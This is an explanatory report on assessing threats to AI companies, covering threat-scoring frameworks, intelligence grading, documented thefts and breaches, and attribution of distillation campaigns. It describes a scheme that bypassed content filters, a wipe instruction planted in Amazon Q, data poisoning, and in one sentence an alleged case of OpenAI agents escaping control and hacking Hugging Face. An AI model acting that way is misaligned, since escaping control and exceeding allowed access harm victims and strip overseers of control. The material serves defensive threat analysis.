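Hidden instructions get a high priority because attackers have used them against other agents and this agent reads strangers' e-mails. The memory-altering attack, called Rowhammer, reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists it among attacks that researchers had described but ATLAS did not include at the time. The shop should consider what damage Rowhammer would do, but this is not urgent.

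Attackers have put malicious code in model files, so the shop's safety depends on whether its software refuses such files. Schechter and colleagues recommend checking the defence in a case like this, so the threat gets medium rather than low priority. An attempt to infer training data, another threat listed in *Securing AI Systems*, is pointless while the shop has no such data. If the shop later trained the model on customers' letters, this threat would move to the "could happen" column.

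SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues at MITRE, helps with the theory question by linking ATLAS techniques to the security controls in NIST's catalogue. It divides a system into its surroundings (such as networks and storage), its software platform, the model and the data. It also supplies interview questions, since one control may need different checks in different parts of the system. For instance, if the shop restricts who can change the model but lets anyone edit its data, an attack through the data is still possible.

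The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2* also offers a scoring system. A technique gets a theory point for each of seven factors it meets, such as a published demonstration or a publicly available tool, and an evidence point for each of six others, such as use by a group that attacks the same industry. In its example, stealing data by Bluetooth from a fictional medical device scored six theory points but only one evidence point, which gave it medium priority. The centre suggests changing the weights or thresholds when a technology is too new for much evidence to exist, and AI is an obvious case.

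Three of the six evidence factors count only events from the past 30 or 90 days. The centre set these limits to keep stale information from inflating the scores, which is reasonable for deciding what to fix this month. But the limits can understate the threat from spies. If a company discovers a theft of its model weights a year later, the theft adds nothing to the score for recent campaigns, even though the intelligence service behind it may want the next model just as much. An assessor who uses the scores to compare actors should probably drop the time limits.

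### From a list of techniques to a list of actors

The grid ranks techniques, but the assessor also has to name actors, usually by using ATT&CK. The assessor looks up which groups have used each technique that would work on the system, then ranks the groups by number of matches. The centre also recommends searching the group profiles by industry. For its medical device, a search for "medical" found FIN7, a criminal group that had targeted medical equipment before.

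Matching threat groups to a system by their techniques is difficult even for ordinary computer systems. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) analysed the April 2024 version of ATT&CK, which had 152 groups. Of these, 72 used phishing with an infected attachment, so finding that it would work on a system rules out only about half the list. Only 34 percent of the groups had a technique that no other group shared.

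The profiles also vary in length. A quarter of the groups had at most seven recorded techniques, while the North Korean group Lazarus had 92, so a simple count of matches will put Lazarus near the top for almost any system. Lazarus may well be that versatile, but analysts have also studied it for years, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the short profiles are incomplete. MITRE's staff had linked 451 techniques to groups, but Saha and colleagues found 470 in only 122 of the reports that ATT&CK draws on.

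Matching techniques to known groups can fail altogether when the techniques target AI. Saha and colleagues found no known group for 46.3 percent of ATT&CK's techniques. ATLAS has no group profiles, and when one of its case studies describes an exercise, the "attacker" is a research team. Suppose a developer finds that phishing, stolen passwords and distillation would all work against it. ATT&CK links dozens of groups to the first two but none to distillation, so the resulting list includes many groups that phish and leaves out rival developers.

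It is safer to start with a list of people who would gain from an attack and use matching techniques only to add to it. If a group has a motive and has used a technique that works on the system, that is a good reason to look at it more closely, but the lack of a match is a poor reason to rule anyone out. More named users of these techniques may appear as MITRE publishes more incidents, but *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, which means it can only record them after they happen.

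### Grading a report and stating a probability

Intelligence officers often grade what they receive with the Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence and which NATO countries still use. The code uses a letter to rate the source and a number to rate the information.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
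| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

The two ratings are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular claim is true. If an unknown person on a forum offers a company's stolen weights for sale, the offer starts as F6. If the seller then posts a sample that matches the real weights, the claim to have at least some of them becomes F1. A respected security firm's report of what it heard from one unnamed client might get B3.

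The "confirmed" grade is easy to give by mistake. Bouwman and colleagues noticed that paid reports often drew on independent researchers' public posts, even including screenshots of their tweets. An assessor who reads the tweet, the paid report and a news article about the report may have three documents that all rely on the same source. Before giving a 1, the assessor should find out where each source got its information.

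Words such as "likely" need the same care, because one reader may take "likely" to mean 55 percent and another 90 percent. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, assigns each of these terms a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
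| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the probability of an event from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate, and forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. An assessor might write that a rival is likely to try distillation this year, and then in a new sentence that confidence is low because the estimate rests on one developer's report. If the two are combined as "likely, with low confidence", an owner may take it to mean "unlikely".

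### Why the ablest attackers leave the least evidence

Every source described so far depends on somebody noticing an attack, and skilled attackers are better at staying unnoticed. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts on AI companies in a year and an intelligence service makes ten. If defenders notice half of the criminals' attempts and one in twenty of the service's, they will record about 50 criminal attempts and, on average, half an attempt by the service. The records would make criminals look a hundred times as active as the service when they were only ten times as active.

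AI systems make this worse in one respect, because a company whose weights have been copied still has the originals and may not notice the theft. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, announce themselves because they want to be paid.

Saha and colleagues found that published reporting concentrates on high-profile groups, and ATT&CK's profiles cover mostly state-backed ones. Security firms hunt for such groups because governments and banks pay them to. The existence of capable state groups is therefore well documented, but how often they attack, and whom, remains hidden. An AI company can be fairly sure that such groups exist without knowing whether one is in its network.

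Finding no sign of an attack is stronger evidence that none happened if the organisation was likely to notice one. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50 percent chance that a certain actor attempted a break-in this year, and the logs contain no sign of one. If the security team notices 90 percent of such attempts, the initial chance of an unnoticed attempt was 5 percent, and the chance of no attempt was 50 percent. The probability of an attempt therefore falls to 5/55, or about 9 percent, which is "very unlikely" in the directive's terms. If the team notices only 10 percent, the probability falls to 45/95, or about 47 percent, which is still a "roughly even chance".

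The detection rates in such a calculation are guesses, although a company can improve them by hiring testers to break in and counting how often its staff notice. Even a rough guess is worth writing next to each actor on the list. Because a company is more likely to detect a lone hacker than an intelligence service, a year without signs of either is a good reason to worry less about lone hackers but should change the estimate for intelligence services very little.

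## Who is known to have attacked AI systems

Although skilled attackers often stay hidden, courts, governments and victims have described attacks on AI systems by employees, criminals, pranksters and people with suspected links to states. These accounts vary in reliability. A conviction is more reliable than an indictment because the defence has had a chance to challenge the prosecution's account. A company that reports a break-in usually knows more about what it lost than about who was responsible, and it has an interest in making the loss sound small.

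### Insiders who took or sabotaged their employers' work

The theft with the strongest evidence took place at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The indictment accused him of copying text into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

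The files described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its largest models. They covered its custom processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, but they contained no model weights. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

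Ding wanted to use the know-how in his own company. Prosecutors told the court that the thefts began while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive while still employed by Google. To attract investors, he promised an AI supercomputer based on copied and adapted Google designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

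In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would benefit one. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it.

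Prosecutors had some evidence of a connection. Ding had applied for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote in his application that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also argued that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. But The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove such intent through communications, payments or a documented relationship. The judge did not think they had shown enough.

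An assessor doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt and may still think that Chinese state bodies would have gained from Ding's company, but that is a much weaker claim than that a Chinese agency sent him. On the evidence so far, he belongs on a list of attackers as an insider who wanted to start a rival company. Someone who had read only the Justice Department's announcement in January would probably have listed him as a state spy.

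*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received a year in prison less one day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. This light punishment may not deter other engineers who have investors waiting. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

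In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; its investor, the start-up programme MiraclePlus; and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in the theft or benefiting from it. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions are an official attribution, but they involve no jury and need much less proof than a conviction.

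A company that accuses a competitor of taking its secrets through former employees has to show that the competitor knew. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit for good in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge did so because even xAI's amended complaint had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling doesn't settle what any former employee took, but an assessor shouldn't count the case as a proven theft by a rival.

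Insiders can do damage without stealing anything. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. This account comes from ByteDance itself, which had good reason to reassure its customers but little reason to invent the sabotage.

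### Spying with a suspected state behind it

An untried criminal case against a former OpenAI engineer may provide the clearest example yet of a state spying on an AI company. US prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent.

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan, the arrested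 Saudi national, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that a second recorder allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October. OpenAI said that the thief had taken no model weights, source code or customer data. Those are all files, but a recorder in a meeting room captures conversations, and the meetings in that room would have been a good source of algorithmic insights. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and by mid-October nobody had said publicly what they were.

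The alleged link to Saudi Arabia grew stronger over six weeks. On 14 October, Constantin wrote that prosecutors had alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government. Later that month, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia. In November, Moon's (2026) *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* described further allegations that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents.

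A well-connected person can have such contacts without spying for anyone, so the trial will have to establish who the recordings were for. If the allegations are true, the state involved is an American partner, and a company that had planned only for China and Russia would have missed the threat.

State-linked groups have also tried to break into AI organisations by e-mail. In May 2024 the security firm Proofpoint reported that someone had sent malicious software to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. In October OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected was based in China had sent such messages to its own staff. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help with an error and attached a file that would have let them control the recipient's computer. OpenAI said it had blocked the messages before they reached work inboxes.

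In this case, the victim and the security firm Proofpoint both described the same group and the same kind of malicious software, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempt happened. Its origin is less certain, because Proofpoint relied partly on earlier research that linked the software to Chinese speakers, who may not work for the Chinese government. No one outside the group knows what it wanted, though Proofpoint guessed that it was after unpublished information about generative AI.

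An earlier attack on OpenAI succeeded in early 2023, when a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems. The public learned of it only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* relays the newspaper's report, in which unnamed company sources said the hacker reached only an employee discussion forum. Staff used such forums to discuss the design of OpenAI's technology, so the hacker may have learned something useful. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and did not inform the FBI. They may have been right, but because of their decision, no outside investigator checked.

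### Criminals who steal access, data and computing power

Most criminals need something they can sell quickly, and access to a running model suits them well. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a scheme to resell access to its AI services. It called the group Storm-2139. ("Storm" and a number is Microsoft's label for a group it is still trying to identify.)

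Some members of the group wrote software that used stolen customer keys to send requests to Microsoft's models and helped users get round the filters on harmful content. Others adapted the software and sold it as a service with instructions. The buyers then made the pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. The group found the keys largely in places where customers had carelessly left them exposed, and did not break into Microsoft to get them.

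In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members of the group, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court had already let Microsoft seize a website the group used, and Microsoft said members began blaming one another online after the seizure. The court's preliminary order is some evidence that the complaint was credible, but the names come from Microsoft, the victim, rather than from a verdict.

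The paying customer bears much of the cost. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, described a similar scheme in May 2024 and estimated that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges on a victim's account. That figure is a worst case, based on account usage limits.

Other attackers steal computing power. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had spent seven months exploiting Ray, free software that spreads AI work over many computers. Ray lets anyone who can reach its control page run programs, and some owners had left it open to the internet. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and could also collect passwords stored on them. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it had always told users to keep Ray on a private network. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters but did not know who was responsible. The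 mining suggests criminals who wanted money, although the same access would have let them copy or alter the models.

Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered both kinds of theft in October 2026. It discovered the first attack on 6 October, and its investigators concluded that a well-known criminal group, acting for money, had stolen billing information and digital keys, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and used that access to run their own program on them. Across the two attacks, the intruders obtained internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related material.

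Palo Alto Networks, a large security firm, helped Fireworks, but the public account comes from Fireworks itself and does not name the group. An assessor at another company can conclude from it that criminals are attacking firms that run AI models, but cannot easily look up what else the group does without its name.

### Attacks through suppliers and shared software

The October attacks also affected customers of Notion, which makes software for organising documents and used Fireworks as a supplier. In the second break-in, the criminals went through a cloud provider to reach Fireworks and its customers' data. A business could therefore have lost data to an attack on companies it had never dealt with.

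Attackers have also used open-source packages, which are free software that anyone can download and build on. PyTorch, a program researchers use to build and train models, depends on a package called torchtriton. In December 2022, somebody published a malicious package with the same name on the main public library for Python. For five days, people who installed the newest test version of PyTorch received the malicious package, because the installer gave the public library priority over PyTorch's own. The package collected login keys and other files from their computers and sent them elsewhere.

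PyTorch's maintainers disclosed the attack. The person behind the package claimed to be a researcher who had wanted to demonstrate the weakness and would delete the data, but nobody could verify this. People whose keys had left their machines had to replace those keys whether or not the claim was true. An assessor counting criminals would have to list this attacker as "unknown".

In July 2025 a hacker gained access to an AI agent's permissions through its supplier, Amazon. The hacker proposed a change to the public code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon released a version containing it to users. The change included an instruction to wipe the user's files and cloud storage. Amazon said that no customer had lost anything, and a mistake in the code apparently kept the instruction from running. The hacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim had been to embarrass Amazon over its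 security. If so, the attack was a protest that came close to being very destructive.

An attack on Drift, a sales chatbot, caused actual losses in August 2025. Drift held digital passes that let it read its customers' sales records in Salesforce, a popular business database. Google's security researchers reported that a group they labelled UNC6395 had stolen the passes and used them to copy data, and that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The passes gave the attackers direct access to the records, so they didn't need to trick the chatbot. UNC stands for "uncategorised", and Google did not say whether the group worked for itself or for a state.

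### Data poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers have poisoned models many times in experiments, but real cases are few and arguable. The best known dates from March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users bombarded it with racist and sexist messages, and it began to produce similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by some of the users. Part of the abuse was simpler than poisoning, since Tay would repeat a sentence on request, but users did exploit the fact that it learned from them.

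A Russian case is more serious but less certain. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories the network had spread, the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Few people read the network's sites, so some researchers suspect that it publishes articles to get them into the text collected for AI models.

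That explanation is plausible, but the test can't establish it, because many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false article can reach a user without having been in the training data. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated the network's claims much less often, and suggested that they repeat them mainly when few better sources discuss the subject. NewsGuard had chosen false stories that the network promoted, which is a reasonable way to look for a weakness but exaggerates how often an ordinary user would see such stories repeated. The articles exist and have a clear Russian slant, but it remains unproven that anyone has changed a model's training with them.

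### Stolen weights

People have taken and published model weights at least three times, though never the secret weights of a leading company's best model. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repository of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools. The company confirmed the break-in, and its image model soon circulated online. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

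The weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked in March 2023. Meta had offered them only to approved researchers, but about a week after announcing the model, an anonymous user posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. The weights probably came from someone with legitimate access, since hundreds of people had such access and Meta reported no break-in. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online without authorisation. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer that had received early access.

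All three leaks became known because somebody posted the files. A spy or a rival developer who copied weights would keep them private. The known leaks therefore involve the people least interested in secrecy, and a company can learn little about theft by states from these cases.

### The record by actor and asset

In the table below, "proved in court" means a conviction stands. "Officially attributed" means a government or its prosecutors have publicly blamed someone. "Reported" covers accounts from victims, security firms and journalists, including cases where the type of attacker is a guess. "Only feared" means the attack is plausible but none of the cases above involved it. Ding appears twice because he was an insider and also founded a would-be rival.

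| Asset | State | Rival developer | Criminal group | Activist or lone hacker | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only feared | Only feared | Only feared | Reported (NovelAI, culprit unknown) | Reported (Mistral's customer; sabotage at ByteDance) |
| Algorithmic insights | Officially attributed (recorder at OpenAI, not yet tried) | Proved in court (Ding) | Only feared | Reported (OpenAI's staff forum) | Proved in court (Ding) |
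| Training data | Reported, disputed (Pravda network) | Only feared | Reported (datasets at Fireworks) | Reported (Tay) | Only feared |
| Access to the running model | Reported (developers have closed accounts they linked to states) | Officially attributed (distillation campaigns) | Reported (Storm-2139) | Reported (Storm-2139's buyers) | Only feared |
| Computing power | Only feared | Only feared | Reported (Ray clusters; Fireworks) | Only feared | Only feared |
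| An agent's tools and accounts | Only feared | Only feared | Reported (Drift, culprit uncertain) | Reported (Amazon Q) | Only feared |

AI agents that attack without orders, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, fit none of these columns. California is suing OpenAI over that break-in and alleges that the company's agents escaped its control more than 80 times, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

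Based on the table, an owner has good reason to plan for employees who leave with know-how and for criminals who want access or processors. The owner can plan for both without guessing about secret capabilities. The evidence on criminals comes mostly from victims and security firms, but several of them independently describe similar methods, and the motive is obvious.

Convictions depend on which attackers the police can reach, and insiders are the easiest, so the table does not rank actors by how dangerous they are. Both cells marked "proved in court" depend on one man, whom prosecutors could convict because he had worked under his own name for a company in California. A foreign intelligence officer who attacks from abroad will probably never stand trial there.

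The lack of reported thefts of frontier weights is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody has stolen any, or perhaps somebody has and the owner never noticed or chose not to disclose it. The break-in at OpenAI's forum stayed out of the news for more than a year, although the company knew about it. An owner whose weights would interest a state should treat the threat of theft as unknown rather than absent.

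## Attributing an attack to an actor, with the distillation campaigns as the case

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. It draws on much of the same evidence as a forecast of who may attack next, but a developer can expect rival laboratories to distill its model next year without knowing who opened the suspicious accounts it found this morning.

The forecast gives a starting estimate of who opened the accounts. Attributing the accounts then improves the next forecast, because a laboratory that has run thousands of false accounts clearly wants the model's answers and can get them. If the accounts belong to a reseller, the developer learns that people will pay for access it has tried to deny them.

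How exact the attribution has to be depends on the decision it supports. To close the accounts, the developer only needs to know that their activity breaks its rules. To choose defences, it may be enough to know that a well-funded laboratory is behind the accounts. A lawsuit or a sanction requires identifying the specific actor responsible.

### Arranging the evidence with the Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) breaks an attack into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. These four features are the corners of the diamond. "Capability" means the tools and techniques used in the event, which is narrower than the capability an assessor rates. "Infrastructure" means whatever the attack passes through, such as servers, internet addresses and accounts.

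An analyst starts at a corner they know something about and works along the edges to the others. For suspected distillation, this might go as follows:

1. **Victim.** The developer notices 300 accounts asking its model very similar questions about repairing computer code.
2. **Capability.** The questions follow one template. A search of the logs for its wording finds another 200 accounts.
3. **Infrastructure.** The 500 accounts share 40 payment cards and connect through one relay service. A search for the cards turns up more accounts, with different questions.
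4. **Adversary.** A few requests contain the name of an engineer who works at a rival laboratory.

The analyst should record how confident they are in each link, because a mistake at the second step carries through to the fourth. For example, if the template came from a popular online guide, the extra 200 accounts may belong to unrelated people.

The model also separates the adversary who operates an attack from the "customer" who benefits from it. The distinction matters for distillation because of "transfer stations", which are relay services between Chinese users and American models. According to the national-security publication Lawfare, their users include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists, who get discounts of as much as 70 to 90 percent off official prices. The stations can afford this partly because they sell Chinese model makers records of their users' requests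 and the answers. A laboratory can therefore train on a model's answers without ever querying it, and the developer's logs will contain only requests from the station's customers.

### Comparing the explanations

The Diamond Model arranges evidence but gives no way to choose between suspects. Intelligence analysts often use the analysis of competing hypotheses for that, a method that Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

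1. List all the reasonable explanations.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against them.
3. Make a table and judge how well each item fits each explanation.
4. Revise the explanations, and drop items that fit all of them equally well.
5. Draw a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove explanations.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
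7. Report how likely each explanation is, including those that lost.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

For the cluster of 500 accounts, the table might begin like this:

| Evidence | Rival laboratory | Reseller with many clients | Large honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many accounts share a payment card | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The accounts use false names | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
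| Tens of thousands of near-identical questions on one topic | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The same accounts also ask for recipes and help with homework | Fits poorly | Fits | Does not fit |

The shared cards fit every hypothesis, so the analyst drops them even though they look suspicious. The false names rule out an honest customer unless they are nicknames that employees chose, which the analyst should check because so much depends on it. The recipes are evidence against a laboratory, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a relay network that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The analyst should therefore return to the first step and add the hypothesis of a laboratory that buys its access from a reseller.

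The new explanation fits all four items, but this supports it less than it appears to. A laboratory hidden among a reseller's clients would be consistent with almost any mixture of requests, so the recipes are hardly evidence for it.

The method's record is mixed. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with untrained colleagues on a probability problem. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better, but its final answers were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy substantially. The table is still a good way to stop a team from fixing on its first suspect, but the team needs another way to estimate probabilities.

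### Putting odds on a suspect

Suppose the developer has reduced the explanations to two, a rival laboratory and a reseller. From past cases, it thinks a reseller is behind four clusters in five. The prior odds of laboratory to reseller are then 1 to 4, or 20 percent. It now finds the tens of thousands of near-identical questions and judges that this is ten times likelier if a laboratory is responsible. Multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the new odds:

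(1 to 4) × 10 = 10 to 4, and 10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71 percent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 clusters, 20 belong to laboratories and 80 to resellers. If half of the laboratories' clusters and one in twenty of the resellers' contain such questions, the developer is looking at one of 14 clusters, 10 from laboratories and 4 from resellers. The chance that it belongs to a laboratory is therefore 10 in 14.

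Next, the developer notices that the questions also ask the model to write out its reasoning. By itself, this clue would also be ten times more likely if the actor were a laboratory. Multiplying the odds by ten again gives 100 to 4, or 96 percent, which seems to settle the attribution.

But one template can produce both clues, so the second adds little once the developer knows the first. Suppose nine of the laboratories' ten clusters with repeated questions also ask for reasoning, as do three of the resellers' four. The odds that a cluster with both clues comes from a laboratory are then 9 to 3, a probability of 75 percent. A developer that treated the clues as independent would put the chance of accusing the wrong party at one in 26, when it is actually one in four.

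The prior can also introduce the same mistake. If a clue is equally likely under both explanations, the developer's estimate that the actor is a reseller stays at 80 percent. The developer may sensibly record "probably a reseller", but if it later counts that entry as a new case of reselling, its next prior will go up even though it has learned nothing. Only attributions that rest on evidence from the attack itself should go into the next forecast.

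### What the developers found

In January 2025, OpenAI became the first to accuse DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of distilling its models. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described distillation of their models. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic gave the fullest description, reporting three campaigns against its Claude models, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used relay services to reach it.

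| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as the sender's internet address and software. It is the strongest evidence in the table, since a reseller's ordinary clients would have no reason to leave traces of Moonshot's senior staff. Anthropic also reported that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own systems. It expressed high confidence in each attribution but did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check that evidence.

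Other clues are weaker than they seem. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A reseller's clients would also want the newest model, though perhaps fewer of them would switch on the first day. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could easily pass for a busy programmer's, and the developer can see the campaign only by comparing accounts.

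Anthropic's own interests are also a reason to want confirmation from somebody else. It sells a competing product, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies that they accused of running distillation campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the scale at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

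The agencies say the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers that offer the same models, and aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through one account and strip out information about the user. The companies also used transfer stations and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of engineers to share. When a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched the requests to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to detect whether a developer had begun to degrade them.

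For developers, the agencies list warning signs:

- usage far out of proportion to the subscription
- new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once
- traffic on the scale of a large company's
- groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details
- frequent switching between models
- thousands to millions of questions on a single topic

The last three come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also reports that the agencies matched the methods to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue but found four groups of techniques that ATLAS lacked, such as sharing out subscriptions and choosing the cheapest route for each request. An assessor relying on ATLAS alone would have missed these techniques.

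None of these signs proves distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that a business that uses AI heavily can produce some of the same signs. The agencies also advise developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

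### The replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

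The agencies' complaint is about false accounts and evasion of access limits, which would break the developers' terms whatever the models' answers were used for. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies call it legitimate in general, but that doesn't address their complaint. The denials hardly affect how likely the accusations are to be true, since both ministries would presumably have issued them either way.

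DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text. Such text makes distillation harder to prove from a finished model, because a Chinese model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from the web.

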